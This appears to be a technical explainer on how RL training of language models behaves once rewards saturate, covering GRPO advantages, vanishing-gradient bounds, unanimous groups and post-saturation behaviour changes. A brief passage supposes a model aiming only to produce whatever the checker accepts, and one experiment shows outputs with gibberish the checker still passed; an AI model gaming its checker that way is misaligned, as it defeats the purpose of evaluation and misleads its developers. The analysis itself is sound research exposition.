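# What shapes a trained policy once its reward is at the maximum

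## What does it mean for a policy to reach the reward ceiling?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving its outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the program so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Researchers first used the method mainly for games and control problems. Developers now also use it in the later stages of training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants.

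Some rewards have a maximum, called the reward ceiling. For example, if a correct answer to an arithmetic problem earns the maximum reward, a model that solves the problem on nearly every attempt has almost nothing left to gain from it. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a growing tension between the ability of models and the usefulness of their training data. As a model improves, it earns the maximum reward on more of the problems it once learned from.

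### Policies, rewards and the update

Training changes the policy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt, x, and the action is the whole response, y, so the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward usually comes once, for the finished response. A game is more complicated because each move changes the position the player faces next.

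Nobody can compute the average reward over every possible response, since there are far too many. Policy-gradient methods work from samples instead. The training program draws a few responses from the current model, scores them, and compares each score with a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on that prompt. It then adjusts the model so that responses above the baseline become more likely and responses below it less likely. For one sampled response the adjustment is

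Δθ = η · A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and η is the step size. A(x, y) is the advantage, the reward of y minus the baseline. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If the advantage is zero, the response contributes nothing to the update.

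Subtracting a baseline has no effect on average. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so an equal push on every response cancels out. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, derives this in a few lines. The baseline does reduce noise. Suppose a model always answers correctly and earns 1 each time. Without a baseline, every sampled response would still get a push of size 1, and these pushes would cancel only over many samples. A baseline of 1 removes the push from every sample.

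### A group of four answers

The training program has to get its baseline from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used method, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the training program samples a group of responses and uses the group's own average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

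Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where rᵢ is the reward of response i. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The group had 64 responses in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the training of a later reasoning model from the same company, which DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes in *DeepSeek-R1*.

If a group of four answers to one maths problem has three right and one wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong answer about −1.73. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gets +0.5 and −1.5, which are in the same proportion.) Training therefore pushes against the wrong answer three times as strongly as it pushes towards each right one,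 and the four advantages sum to zero.

The three right answers get the same number because the formula uses only the rewards, and their rewards are equal. This holds even if one is a neat proof and another rambles for a page before reaching the correct figure.

If the fourth answer is also right, the mean is 1, and the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all 0. To avoid dividing by zero, many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as in the formula in *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Every advantage is then zero. Four wrong answers also give zero advantages, so a group can lack a learning signal because the problem is either too easy or too hard.

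### Where a ceiling comes from

The simplest source of a reward ceiling is a checker that marks each output right or wrong. Training against such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, the model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler could evaluate the model's code against a set of test cases. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that the average reward on a prompt equals the total probability the model puts on correct responses. This total reaches its maximum of 1 when the model never answers wrongly. How the model divides its probability among the correct responses does not affect the total.

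A designer can also create a ceiling by applying a threshold to a finer score. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F earns 1 when the temperature is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It therefore earns the same reward at 70.1 degrees as at 71.9. Capping a test score at a pass mark would have the same effect.

In other tasks, the reward has a maximum even without a cut-off. DeepSeek-AI added a reward to discourage its model from mixing languages in its written reasoning. This reward is the proportion of words in the target language, so it cannot exceed 1. By contrast, in CartPole, a textbook exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, a simple reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so the total has a ceiling only if the designer ends the exercise after a fixed number of steps. Learned reward models, which predict how well people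 would like a response, usually have no built-in maximum either.

These differences affect what one can conclude from a policy's behaviour. The thermostat could still improve on a measure its designer cares about without any change in its reward. A model whose every word is already in the target language cannot raise that proportion further. Whether a policy that always satisfies a maths checker can improve depends on what else one values, since two correct solutions may differ in clarity or length, which the checker never measured. Many training runs also add several rewards together, as DeepSeek-AI did, so a response can be at the ceiling for accuracy and still be able to earn more reward for language.

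(PPO and GRPO also "clip" something, but not the reward. They limit how far one batch of samples can change the probability of a response, and that limit has nothing to do with a reward ceiling.)

### One prompt or the whole training set

A policy can be at the reward ceiling on some prompts and far below it on others. A prompt is saturated when the policy earns the ceiling reward on it almost every time, and ordinary training sets contain both saturated and unsaturated prompts. Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a collection of competition problems called MATH, and it solved 82.5% of them on a single attempt before any further training. That average can include many problems the model always solves and some it almost never solves.

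In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tracked individual prompts while using GRPO to train two small models to call outside software tools. In both runs, only around 20% of the prompts produced groups of responses with different rewards. The rest gave no training signal because every response in the group earned the same reward. Once a prompt reached the ceiling, meaning that the model solved it on every sample during one pass through the data, it usually stayed there on the next pass. For most of training, the probability of this was above 0.8 for single-turn tasks and above 0.9 for multi-turn conversations.

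Yang and colleagues built a training set from saturated prompts alone. They sampled eight solutions to each MATH problem from the untrained model and trained on about 4,300 problems for which all eight were correct. The untrained model was therefore close to the reward ceiling on the whole set. But a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight samples right 43% of the time, so it probably still failed occasionally on some of these problems.

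All prompts share the same weights, so an update that helps with an unsolved problem can also change how the model answers a solved one, even though the solved problem contributes no signal of its own. If every prompt is at the ceiling, that influence also disappears.

### The KL penalty, the entropy bonus and pass@k

Reward is often only one part of what training maximises. The most common addition is a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was when training started. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Writing ref(y | x) for the reference policy's probabilities, the training program subtracts

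β · Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) )

where the sum runs over all responses y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two policies agree, every logarithm is zero and so is the penalty. If the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over four answers and the trained policy gives only one of them, the sum is log 4, or about 1.39.

The strength of the KL penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model permanently to its starting point. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning projects turn them off. GRPO applies the penalty directly in the objective, not through the reward, so it stays in force when every advantage in the group is zero.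 *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that the KL term is then the only thing still guiding the update.

An entropy bonus raises the objective when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs. Entropy is a measure of that spread, and the training program adds

−τ · Σ π(y | x) · log π(y | x)

with τ as the strength of the bonus. For a policy that always gives the same answer the sum is zero. For one that gives four answers equally often, it comes to log 4. The bonus contains no reference policy, and it contains no information about correctness either: taken alone, it is largest when the policy gives every possible output the same probability, wrong ones included.

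The last of these quantities belongs to testing and not to the training objective. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.3 and eight attempts, this comes to about 0.94. The true p is unknown, and using the observed success rate instead gives answers that are consistently too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) therefore proposed an unbiased estimator. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes it, the tester draws n samples, where n is at least k, counts the correct ones, and calculates the probability that k samples picked at random from the n would include at least one correct sample.

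Pass@k adds little on a saturated prompt, where pass@1 is already close to 1. It becomes informative when averaged over many problems, because pass@1 and pass@k can then move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, so its average pass@1 is 0.5 and its average pass@8 is above 0.99. If after training it always solves one problem but solves the other only a tenth of the time, its average pass@1 rises to 0.55 and its average pass@8 falls to about 0.78. Lochab and colleagues report that RLVR often has this effect on real models, and they take it as a sign that training has concentrated probability on a few kinds of solution.

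### What the reward leaves open

Lochab and colleagues also prove that every policy that puts all its probability on correct responses maximises the RLVR objective. This includes a policy that repeats one solution word for word, one that spreads its probability evenly over every valid solution, and anything in between. The proof applies only to the reward, and these policies no longer score the same if the objective includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

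Even when the reward no longer distinguishes between outputs, a trained model still has a usual answer length and a method it uses most often, and it may or may not keep checking its work after finding the solution. Such a policy could be described as satisficing, a term from decision theory for accepting an outcome that is good enough even when a better one is available. It could also be described as arbitrary, meaning that the reward never settled which of the equally good outputs the model should produce, and its behaviour reflects whatever else acted on it during training.

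## Why does the learning signal vanish, and how fast?

If nearly every response to a prompt earns the maximum reward, a policy-gradient update has hardly any difference in reward to use. How quickly the signal fades depends on how many responses the training program samples and how it rescales their rewards.

### A theorem about the spread of rewards

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general form of this point. For a prompt x, let V(x) be the average reward of the model's responses and σ the standard deviation of those rewards. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

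‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the gradient, the update that training would make if it could average over every possible response. L is the number of tokens in a response, and γ measures how much a small change in the weights can alter the model's raw scores for candidate tokens. As long as γ stays bounded, the gradient must shrink to zero as σ does, and a thousandfold fall in σ lowers the bound a hundredfold. The bound proves that the gradient vanishes, but it's too loose to give a good estimate of the gradient's size at any given moment, since 6 · L alone is in the tens of thousands for a long piece of reasoning.

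The proof begins with the way a language model picks a token. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The average push on the score of a token t is then

π(t) · (average reward if t comes next − average reward at this point)

The difference in brackets is small if all continuations earn about the same reward. The factor π(t), the token's own probability, comes from the softmax. It makes the learning signal very small for a token that the model almost never chooses, even if that token would lead to a very different reward. If training adjusted the probabilities directly, this factor would be missing and a rare token could still get a large learning signal.

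Razin and colleagues then split the possible responses by how far their reward is from the average. Responses within a distance c contribute at most 2 · L · γ · c to the gradient. Those farther away can differ a lot in reward, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to σ²/c², so they contribute at most 4 · L · γ · σ²/c². Setting c to σ^(2/3) makes both limits proportional to σ^(2/3), and adding them gives the bound.

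Researchers already knew that the gradient vanishes for a softmax policy that almost always gives the same output. The theorem also covers a policy that spreads its probability over thousands of responses, such as different solutions to the same problem, provided they all earn about the same reward.

The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low, but Razin and colleagues were mainly concerned with low rewards. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, they found many prompts on which older language models earned poor rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little to raise those rewards. They extended the result to PPO and argue that Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve the problem. Adam rescales the update for a whole batch, so a prompt with no spread still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts.

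For a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct response. It is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.3 when p is 0.9, and 0.03 when p is 0.999. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites Razin and colleagues and uses this formula to explain why training stalls on problems that a model nearly always solves.

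### How often a group contains a failure

In practice, training uses only a small group of responses. If the G responses in a group are independent and each is correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are correct is p^G. For groups of eight, that chance is 43% at p = 0.9, 92% at p = 0.99 and 99.2% at p = 0.999. About one group in 13 contains a failure at p = 0.99, and about one in 125 does at p = 0.999. The other groups are all correct and have no effect through the reward.

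All the responses can also be wrong, with probability (1 − p)^G. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calls a group unanimous if all its rewards are equal, and gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated the success rate below which most groups are unanimous, which is 8.3% for groups of eight. The formula is symmetric, so most groups are also unanimous above 91.7%. This upper threshold is 95.8% for groups of 16 and 97.9% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size therefore only halves the failure rate below which most groups provide no learning signal.

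An all-correct group also gives little information about p. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that with eight samples, training can only distinguish success rates of 0/8, 1/8 and so on up to 8/8. Even after 128 correct answers in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

### How hard each method pushes near the ceiling

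Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare training methods using a model with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of success on one prompt:

log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, 2.2 at 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, and they grow without limit as p approaches 1.

Plain policy gradient pushes the log-odds up with strength p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group, so its strength is √(p(1 − p)). Near the ceiling, this is much greater than the strength of plain policy gradient. At p = 0.999, it is 0.032 instead of 0.001.

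In small groups the result is different, because near the ceiling most groups contain no failure and most of the rest contain exactly one. Suppose a group of eight has seven right answers and one wrong. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. In the one-number model, a right answer changes the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p and a wrong answer in proportion to −p. The average push from the group is

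(7 · 0.378 · (1 − p) + 2.646 · p) / 8 = 2.646 / 8 ≈ 0.33

which is √7/8 and does not depend on p. The chance of drawing such a group is 8 · p⁷ · (1 − p), or about 8(1 − p) when p is close to 1. Multiplying the two gives an average strength of about √7 · (1 − p). For groups of any size G, the same steps give √(G − 1) · (1 − p).

The last column of this table uses Bay and Yearick's exact formula, which adds up all the possible mixtures of right and wrong answers.

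| Success rate p | Chance that all 8 are correct | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.209 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.0258 |
| 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.0010 | 0.0316 | 0.0026 |

Near the maximum reward, the learning signal from GRPO with groups of eight shrinks at the same rate as the signal from plain policy gradient. Cutting the failure rate tenfold makes the signal about ten times smaller under both methods, though GRPO's signal is about 2.6 times larger. The rule for very large groups applies only if a group is big enough to include several failures. For a prompt with a 95% success rate, Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 69 responses to reach 95% of the large-group signal strength, while eight responses reach only 54%.

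Kim and colleagues derive √(p(1 − p)) as the weight that GRPO gives each question, but they trained with groups of 16, for which this formula overstates the weight about eightfold at p = 0.999. They also used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its average weight is p(1 − p) · (G − 1)/G, slightly below that of plain policy gradient.

With GRPO, then, the signal on a saturated prompt becomes rare, but training pushes hard against each failure that does turn up. Without the division, the single wrong answer in the group of eight would have an advantage of −0.875, about a third as large. In a group of 64 a single failure gets −7.9. (The same division can magnify small differences in minor reward terms.)

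*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports this multiplier in real training with groups of eight, where it can range from 2, when the rewards split evenly, to 3.02, when one reward differs from the other seven. Among groups with mixed rewards, it averaged 2.43 on easy prompts and 2.84 on hard ones. The hard-prompt average is close to the maximum, so most mixed groups on hard prompts probably contained just one success. But hard prompts contributed to fewer updates, averaging 2.14 steps per run compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

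### Why the policy never quite arrives

A softmax policy can approach the ceiling but cannot reach it. The exponential of any finite score is positive, so every token keeps some probability. Every possible response, including every wrong one, therefore has a probability above zero, and p stays below 1. Reaching 1 exactly would take infinite log-odds. (Computer rounding, or a sampling rule that discards improbable tokens, can remove some failures in practice. Kim and colleagues sampled their training responses without such a rule.)

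Progress also slows as the failure rate falls. Under plain policy gradient with a constant step size, the one-number model takes almost ten times as many updates to cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% as to cut it from 10% to 1%. A real network may not follow this curve, because updates on other prompts also change p.

Kim and colleagues tested how much a model could still learn from problems it rarely fails. They sampled 128 responses from a model with 1.5 billion weights to each of 7,500 MATH problems. The model answered 2,455 problems correctly every time, and another 2,147 correctly between 121 and 127 times. Training on these 2,147 problems raised its average score on five maths benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on an equal number of problems that it solved about half the time raised the score to 44.0%.

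They then reused the same 2,147 problems, but had the model continue from the opening part of a wrong attempt at each one. They chose how much of the attempt to keep so that the model would recover about half the time. This brought the average score to 44.5%. The model clearly still had weaknesses to correct on these problems, but ordinary sampling exposed them too rarely. The experiment covered one small model and one subject, so the gain could differ for other models or subjects.

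### All-correct and all-wrong groups

GRPO also gives zero advantages to an all-wrong group. But the policy could still gain nearly all the reward on a prompt it never solves, whereas it has almost none left to gain on a saturated prompt.

If the policy gets worse, the reward signal grows stronger on a saturated prompt but weaker on a very hard one. Suppose updates on other prompts lower the success rate on a saturated prompt from 0.99 to 0.9. More groups are then mixed, and with groups of eight the average push back towards success grows from 0.026 to 0.209. On a very hard prompt, a drop in the success rate makes mixed groups rarer and the push weaker, so the policy may stay stuck.

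Aphale and Liu saw this kind of decline in a coding model that had gone through too much supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. During GRPO, its average success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, the formula predicts that 85% of groups are unanimous. The true share is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all problems are equally hard, and a mix of easier and harder problems with the same average success rate produces more unanimous groups.

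*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) shows a similar contrast between individual questions, with each question's success rate before training measured over 256 responses. After RLVR, success rates that had been high mostly stayed high or improved, while many questions that the model had rarely solved fell to a success rate of zero.

A policy stuck on a hard prompt needs either a lucky success or outside help. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered only 0.08% of questions correctly with one prompt wording. At that rate, a group of eight answers is all wrong with probability 0.994, so only about 40 groups in a run of 6,400 would have carried any signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups carry a signal. Razin and colleagues recommend a short phase of supervised training before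 reinforcement learning. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on example answers for 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

Some methods treat all-wrong and all-correct groups differently. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep sampling on an all-wrong prompt until a correct answer appears or the budget runs out. For an all-correct group, they replace the observed success rate with a cautious estimate, (correct answers + 1) / (samples + 2). Eight correct answers out of eight then give 0.9 instead of 1, so each answer has a positive advantage. The resulting update still contains no information about which of the eight answers is better.

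### How common unanimous groups are

*EP-GRPO* gives the most detailed count of unanimous groups, from a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. In 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 58.77%, every response in the group earned the same reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. At the overall rate, getting a given number of groups with a learning signal requires sampling about 2.4 times that many groups.

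These figures combine all-correct and all-wrong groups, so they do not show how much of the lost signal comes from the reward ceiling. The increase could mean that the model was mastering more problems, or that it was losing its occasional successes on hard ones. Bay and Yearick's estimate has the same limitation. They used success rates on 215,608 problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

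*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) separates all-wrong prompts from all-correct ones by sampling answers to a fixed set of maths problems at several points in training. During training on maths, the share of all-wrong prompts fell from 20.3% to 11.7% and the share of all-correct prompts grew. During training on instruction following, the all-wrong share on the same maths problems rose from 20.3% to 64.1%, and all-correct prompts almost disappeared. A high total of unanimous groups can therefore accompany either improvement or decline.

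The balance also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, more than 35% of prompts were all-wrong. Across saved versions of the models from two GRPO variants, the all-wrong share had a correlation of −0.86 with relative test performance, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. By contrast, the success rates Kim and colleagues measured imply that at least 44% of groups of 16 on the MATH training set would have been all-correct before training.

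A small training set can saturate especially quickly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts, with eight prompts per step, in which the model met each prompt about 80 times over 300 steps. The model did not learn until the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts. They attribute this to unanimous groups, such as eight refusals of the same harmful request, but do not report how many such groups there were. In *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026), the share of prompts with mixed results also dropped sharply partway through a GRPO run, which the paper attributes to the model having already learned many of them.

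*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends recording the share of unanimous groups from the first training step. Recording all-correct and all-wrong groups separately would be more informative. The developers of DAPO, a GRPO variant, tracked the all-correct share and saw it grow during training. DAPO replaces unanimous groups with groups sampled from other prompts, so every group in a batch provides a signal. However, a saturated prompt still contributes only when the model fails on it.

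## Does behaviour keep changing after the reward stops rising?

A policy near the reward ceiling can change a lot without losing reward, because many different policies earn the same amount. Researchers have seen this happen in a few training runs, mostly with small models and maths problems.

### What a maximal reward leaves undecided

The formal version is Theorem 4.1 of Lochab and colleagues, the result, mentioned earlier, that every policy giving only correct responses maximises the RLVR objective. For a prompt x, this objective is

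J(π) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct responses y

A policy that gives only correct responses has J = 1, the highest possible value. It is a stationary point under the theorem, meaning the gradient of J is zero there. Moving probability from one correct response to another keeps J at 1, so J is flat across all such policies.

The theorem applies at exactly the maximum reward, which a softmax policy never reaches. Slightly below the maximum, two policies that are each right 99.9% of the time earn the same average reward, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses ten. But the gradient there is not zero, and an update that raises the total probability of correct responses can also change how that probability is divided among them, usually in favour of responses that were already common.

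A maximal reward leaves at least three things undetermined: which of several equally rewarded answers the model gives, how it responds to inputs that were not in its training, and what motivates its behaviour.

Tied answers are different responses to one prompt that earn the same reward, like the neat proof and the rambling solution in the earlier example.

The objective J is averaged over training prompts, so two policies that agree on all of those prompts have the same J, even though they can disagree on every other input. Training on one problem affects the answers to others through the shared weights, but the reward doesn't specify how.

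One model might aim to solve the problem, while another might aim to produce whatever the checker will accept. Both earn the maximum reward as long as the checker accepts exactly the correct answers, so something other than the reward determines which motive a model ends up with. Their behaviour would differ only where the checker makes mistakes or is absent. The experiments below measured answers and test scores, so they provide evidence about equally rewarded answers and new inputs but not about motives.

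### A flat average can hide mixed groups

When a training graph levels off near 1, the average reward has stopped rising, but some groups may still contain different rewards. GRPO gets a signal from those groups and none from groups where every reward is the same.

Suppose each batch contains 1,024 responses in groups of eight, and the model succeeds 99.9% of the time. A batch contains about one failure on average, and 64% of batches contain at least one. The average reward looks flat at the maximum on a graph, but a lone failure in a group still gets the large negative advantage calculated earlier. At a success rate of 99.5%, almost every batch includes a failure. Even at 99.99%, about one batch in ten does.

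### Training on a single problem

The best-documented case of behaviour changing after the reward stops rising is an extreme one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on one problem at a time. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight responses to each copy, for a total of 1,024 responses per batch.

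One of these problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, and its last step is the cube root of 2048. The answer key gives 12.8, although the true value is about 12.70. Before training, the model usually got all the earlier steps right, but it gave 12.8 in only 6.3% of samples and 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8%.

Training accuracy on the sail problem saturated before step 100, but the model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1540. Training accuracy on a geometry problem also saturated before step 100, and the average benchmark score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2000. Wang and colleagues call this "post-saturation generalization". Over the whole of training, the average rose from 17.6% to 35.0% with the sail problem and to 35.7% with the geometry problem. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that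 included both raised it to 35.9%.

The 3.4-point gain is probably a little too high, because step 1540 was the best-scoring of the checkpoints saved every 20 steps, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. This bias is less likely to explain a gain of 9.9 points.

A larger concern is that the model may have learned to format its answers properly rather than to reason better. The benchmarks require a boxed final answer, which the untrained model often failed to give. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem and rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong. The benchmark average reached 29.2%, so better formatting could account for about two thirds of the total gain.

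Better answer formatting accounts for much less of the gain after saturation. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 59.6% to 97.4% in the first 60 steps, and accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8%. By step 1860, the boxed share had fallen to 94.2%, but accuracy had risen to 74.0%, a gain of 21 problems. When a second language model graded the answers regardless of whether they were boxed, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 70.6% to 74.6%.

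The model's answers to the sail problem itself also kept changing. At step 500 it wrote an ordinary solution, and by step 1300 it was writing longer solutions in different styles. At step 1860 it mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible text in several languages. The checker accepted all of these responses. On the benchmarks, the model's answers at step 1860 were still readable, and they contained words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often than before.

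Other models didn't improve in the same way. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the sail problem, its benchmark performance declined after about 100 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse before step 200 in almost all their runs, whether they trained it on one problem or many. Behaviour can therefore keep changing after saturation without getting better.

### Which part of the objective caused the gains?

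The training objective in these runs contained the reward, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The optimiser also applied weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each update. Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem with different combinations of these parts. The table gives the best score from each run on MATH500 and on AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems.

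| Parts included | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Reward | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Reward, weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Reward, entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The reward alone produced most of the improvement, and adding weight decay or the KL penalty made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that their result differs from grokking, which depends strongly on weight decay. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and much later begins to do well on new data. Small differences in the table mean little, because the untrained model scores 36.0% or 39.6% on MATH500 depending on the numerical precision of the saved weights.

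These scores cover all of training, including the large gains before saturation. The entropy bonus mattered much more after saturation. Without it, benchmark scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling training responses more randomly, at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6, added another 0.8 points.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the failures that remained. The entropy bonus encourages varied responses, some of which are wrong. The paper gives the training accuracy only as "99.x%", so the exact amount of variation in reward is unknown, but the measured size of the gradient from the reward stayed above zero after step 100. If the success rate was 99.9%, the model would have produced about 1,500 wrong responses between steps 100 and 1540. The average reward was flat during this period, but rewards still varied within some groups of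 responses.

They conjecture that the entropy bonus leads the model to try new ways of solving the problem, and that the reward then suppresses those that give the wrong answer. If they are right, the reward was still shaping behaviour long after training accuracy had levelled off.

The entropy bonus raised MATH500 accuracy to 63.4% within 20 steps even with no reward. The outputs then became random and accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that better formatting explains the early rise.

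They also tried different answer keys for the sail problem. Runs with near-perfect reward on that problem performed very differently on others. With 12.7 as the accepted answer, the best MATH500 score was 73.4%. With the wrong answer 4, the model again learned to earn the reward almost every time, but its best score was 57.0%. That was lower than the 64.4% it reached when the accepted answer was an absurdly large number that it never learned to give.

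### A run that stopped when every group was flat

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, to keep track of facts that change during a long conversation. The model reads one session at a time and rewrites a short set of notes, then answers a question from the notes alone. In one example, a user mentions living in Chicago and later moves to Atlanta. The model earns a reward of 1 if it names Atlanta as the user's current city.

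During GRPO training on 2,000 synthetic conversations with no KL penalty, the average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The training program stopped at step 175, after ten consecutive batches in which all the advantages were zero because every response had succeeded.

Patel tested the model on 78 questions about real conversations. It answered 7 correctly before training and at steps 50 and 100, then 10 at step 150 and 13 at step 175, raising accuracy from 9.0% to 16.7%. All of the improvement came after step 100, when, by Patel's account, the training reward was already levelling off.

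A difference of six questions in a single run is weak evidence. If the trained model kept all seven original correct answers and gained six more, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.03. If it lost one and gained seven, the p-value is 0.07. Patel acknowledges that the experiment needs repeating with several training runs.

Like the one-problem experiment, this run shows test performance changing while the average reward is nearly flat. It can't show what happens once every group is flat, because training stopped at that point. Even ten flat batches don't prove that the model had stopped failing, because 320 successes in a row (32 per batch) are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.9% at the 95% confidence level.

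### When all-correct groups still change the policy

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* follows Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over about 7,500 MATH training problems. Between passes 5 and 20, the model's success rate on these problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its accuracy on the MATH-500 test stayed at around 72%. The average reward was still below its maximum, but the reward on many individual problems was close to it. The share of problems with at least seven correct responses out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3% during training.

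The share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) changed much more than single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). On average across two other benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between training passes 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Pass@256 had begun to fall earlier. The untrained model averages about 26% for pass@1 and 79.7% for pass@256 across the two benchmarks, so roughly half of the total loss in pass@256 occurred during the first five training passes, when pass@1 was improving quickly.

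The researchers use "overtraining" to mean further updates on a problem that can no longer improve the chosen measure. For pass@256, this point comes very early. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, the chance that all 256 attempts fail is

(7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

Making the model more reliable on that problem raises pass@1 but has almost no effect on pass@256. The same updates can still make other problems harder to solve, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The model learned, mostly early in training, to solve some problems it had never solved in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

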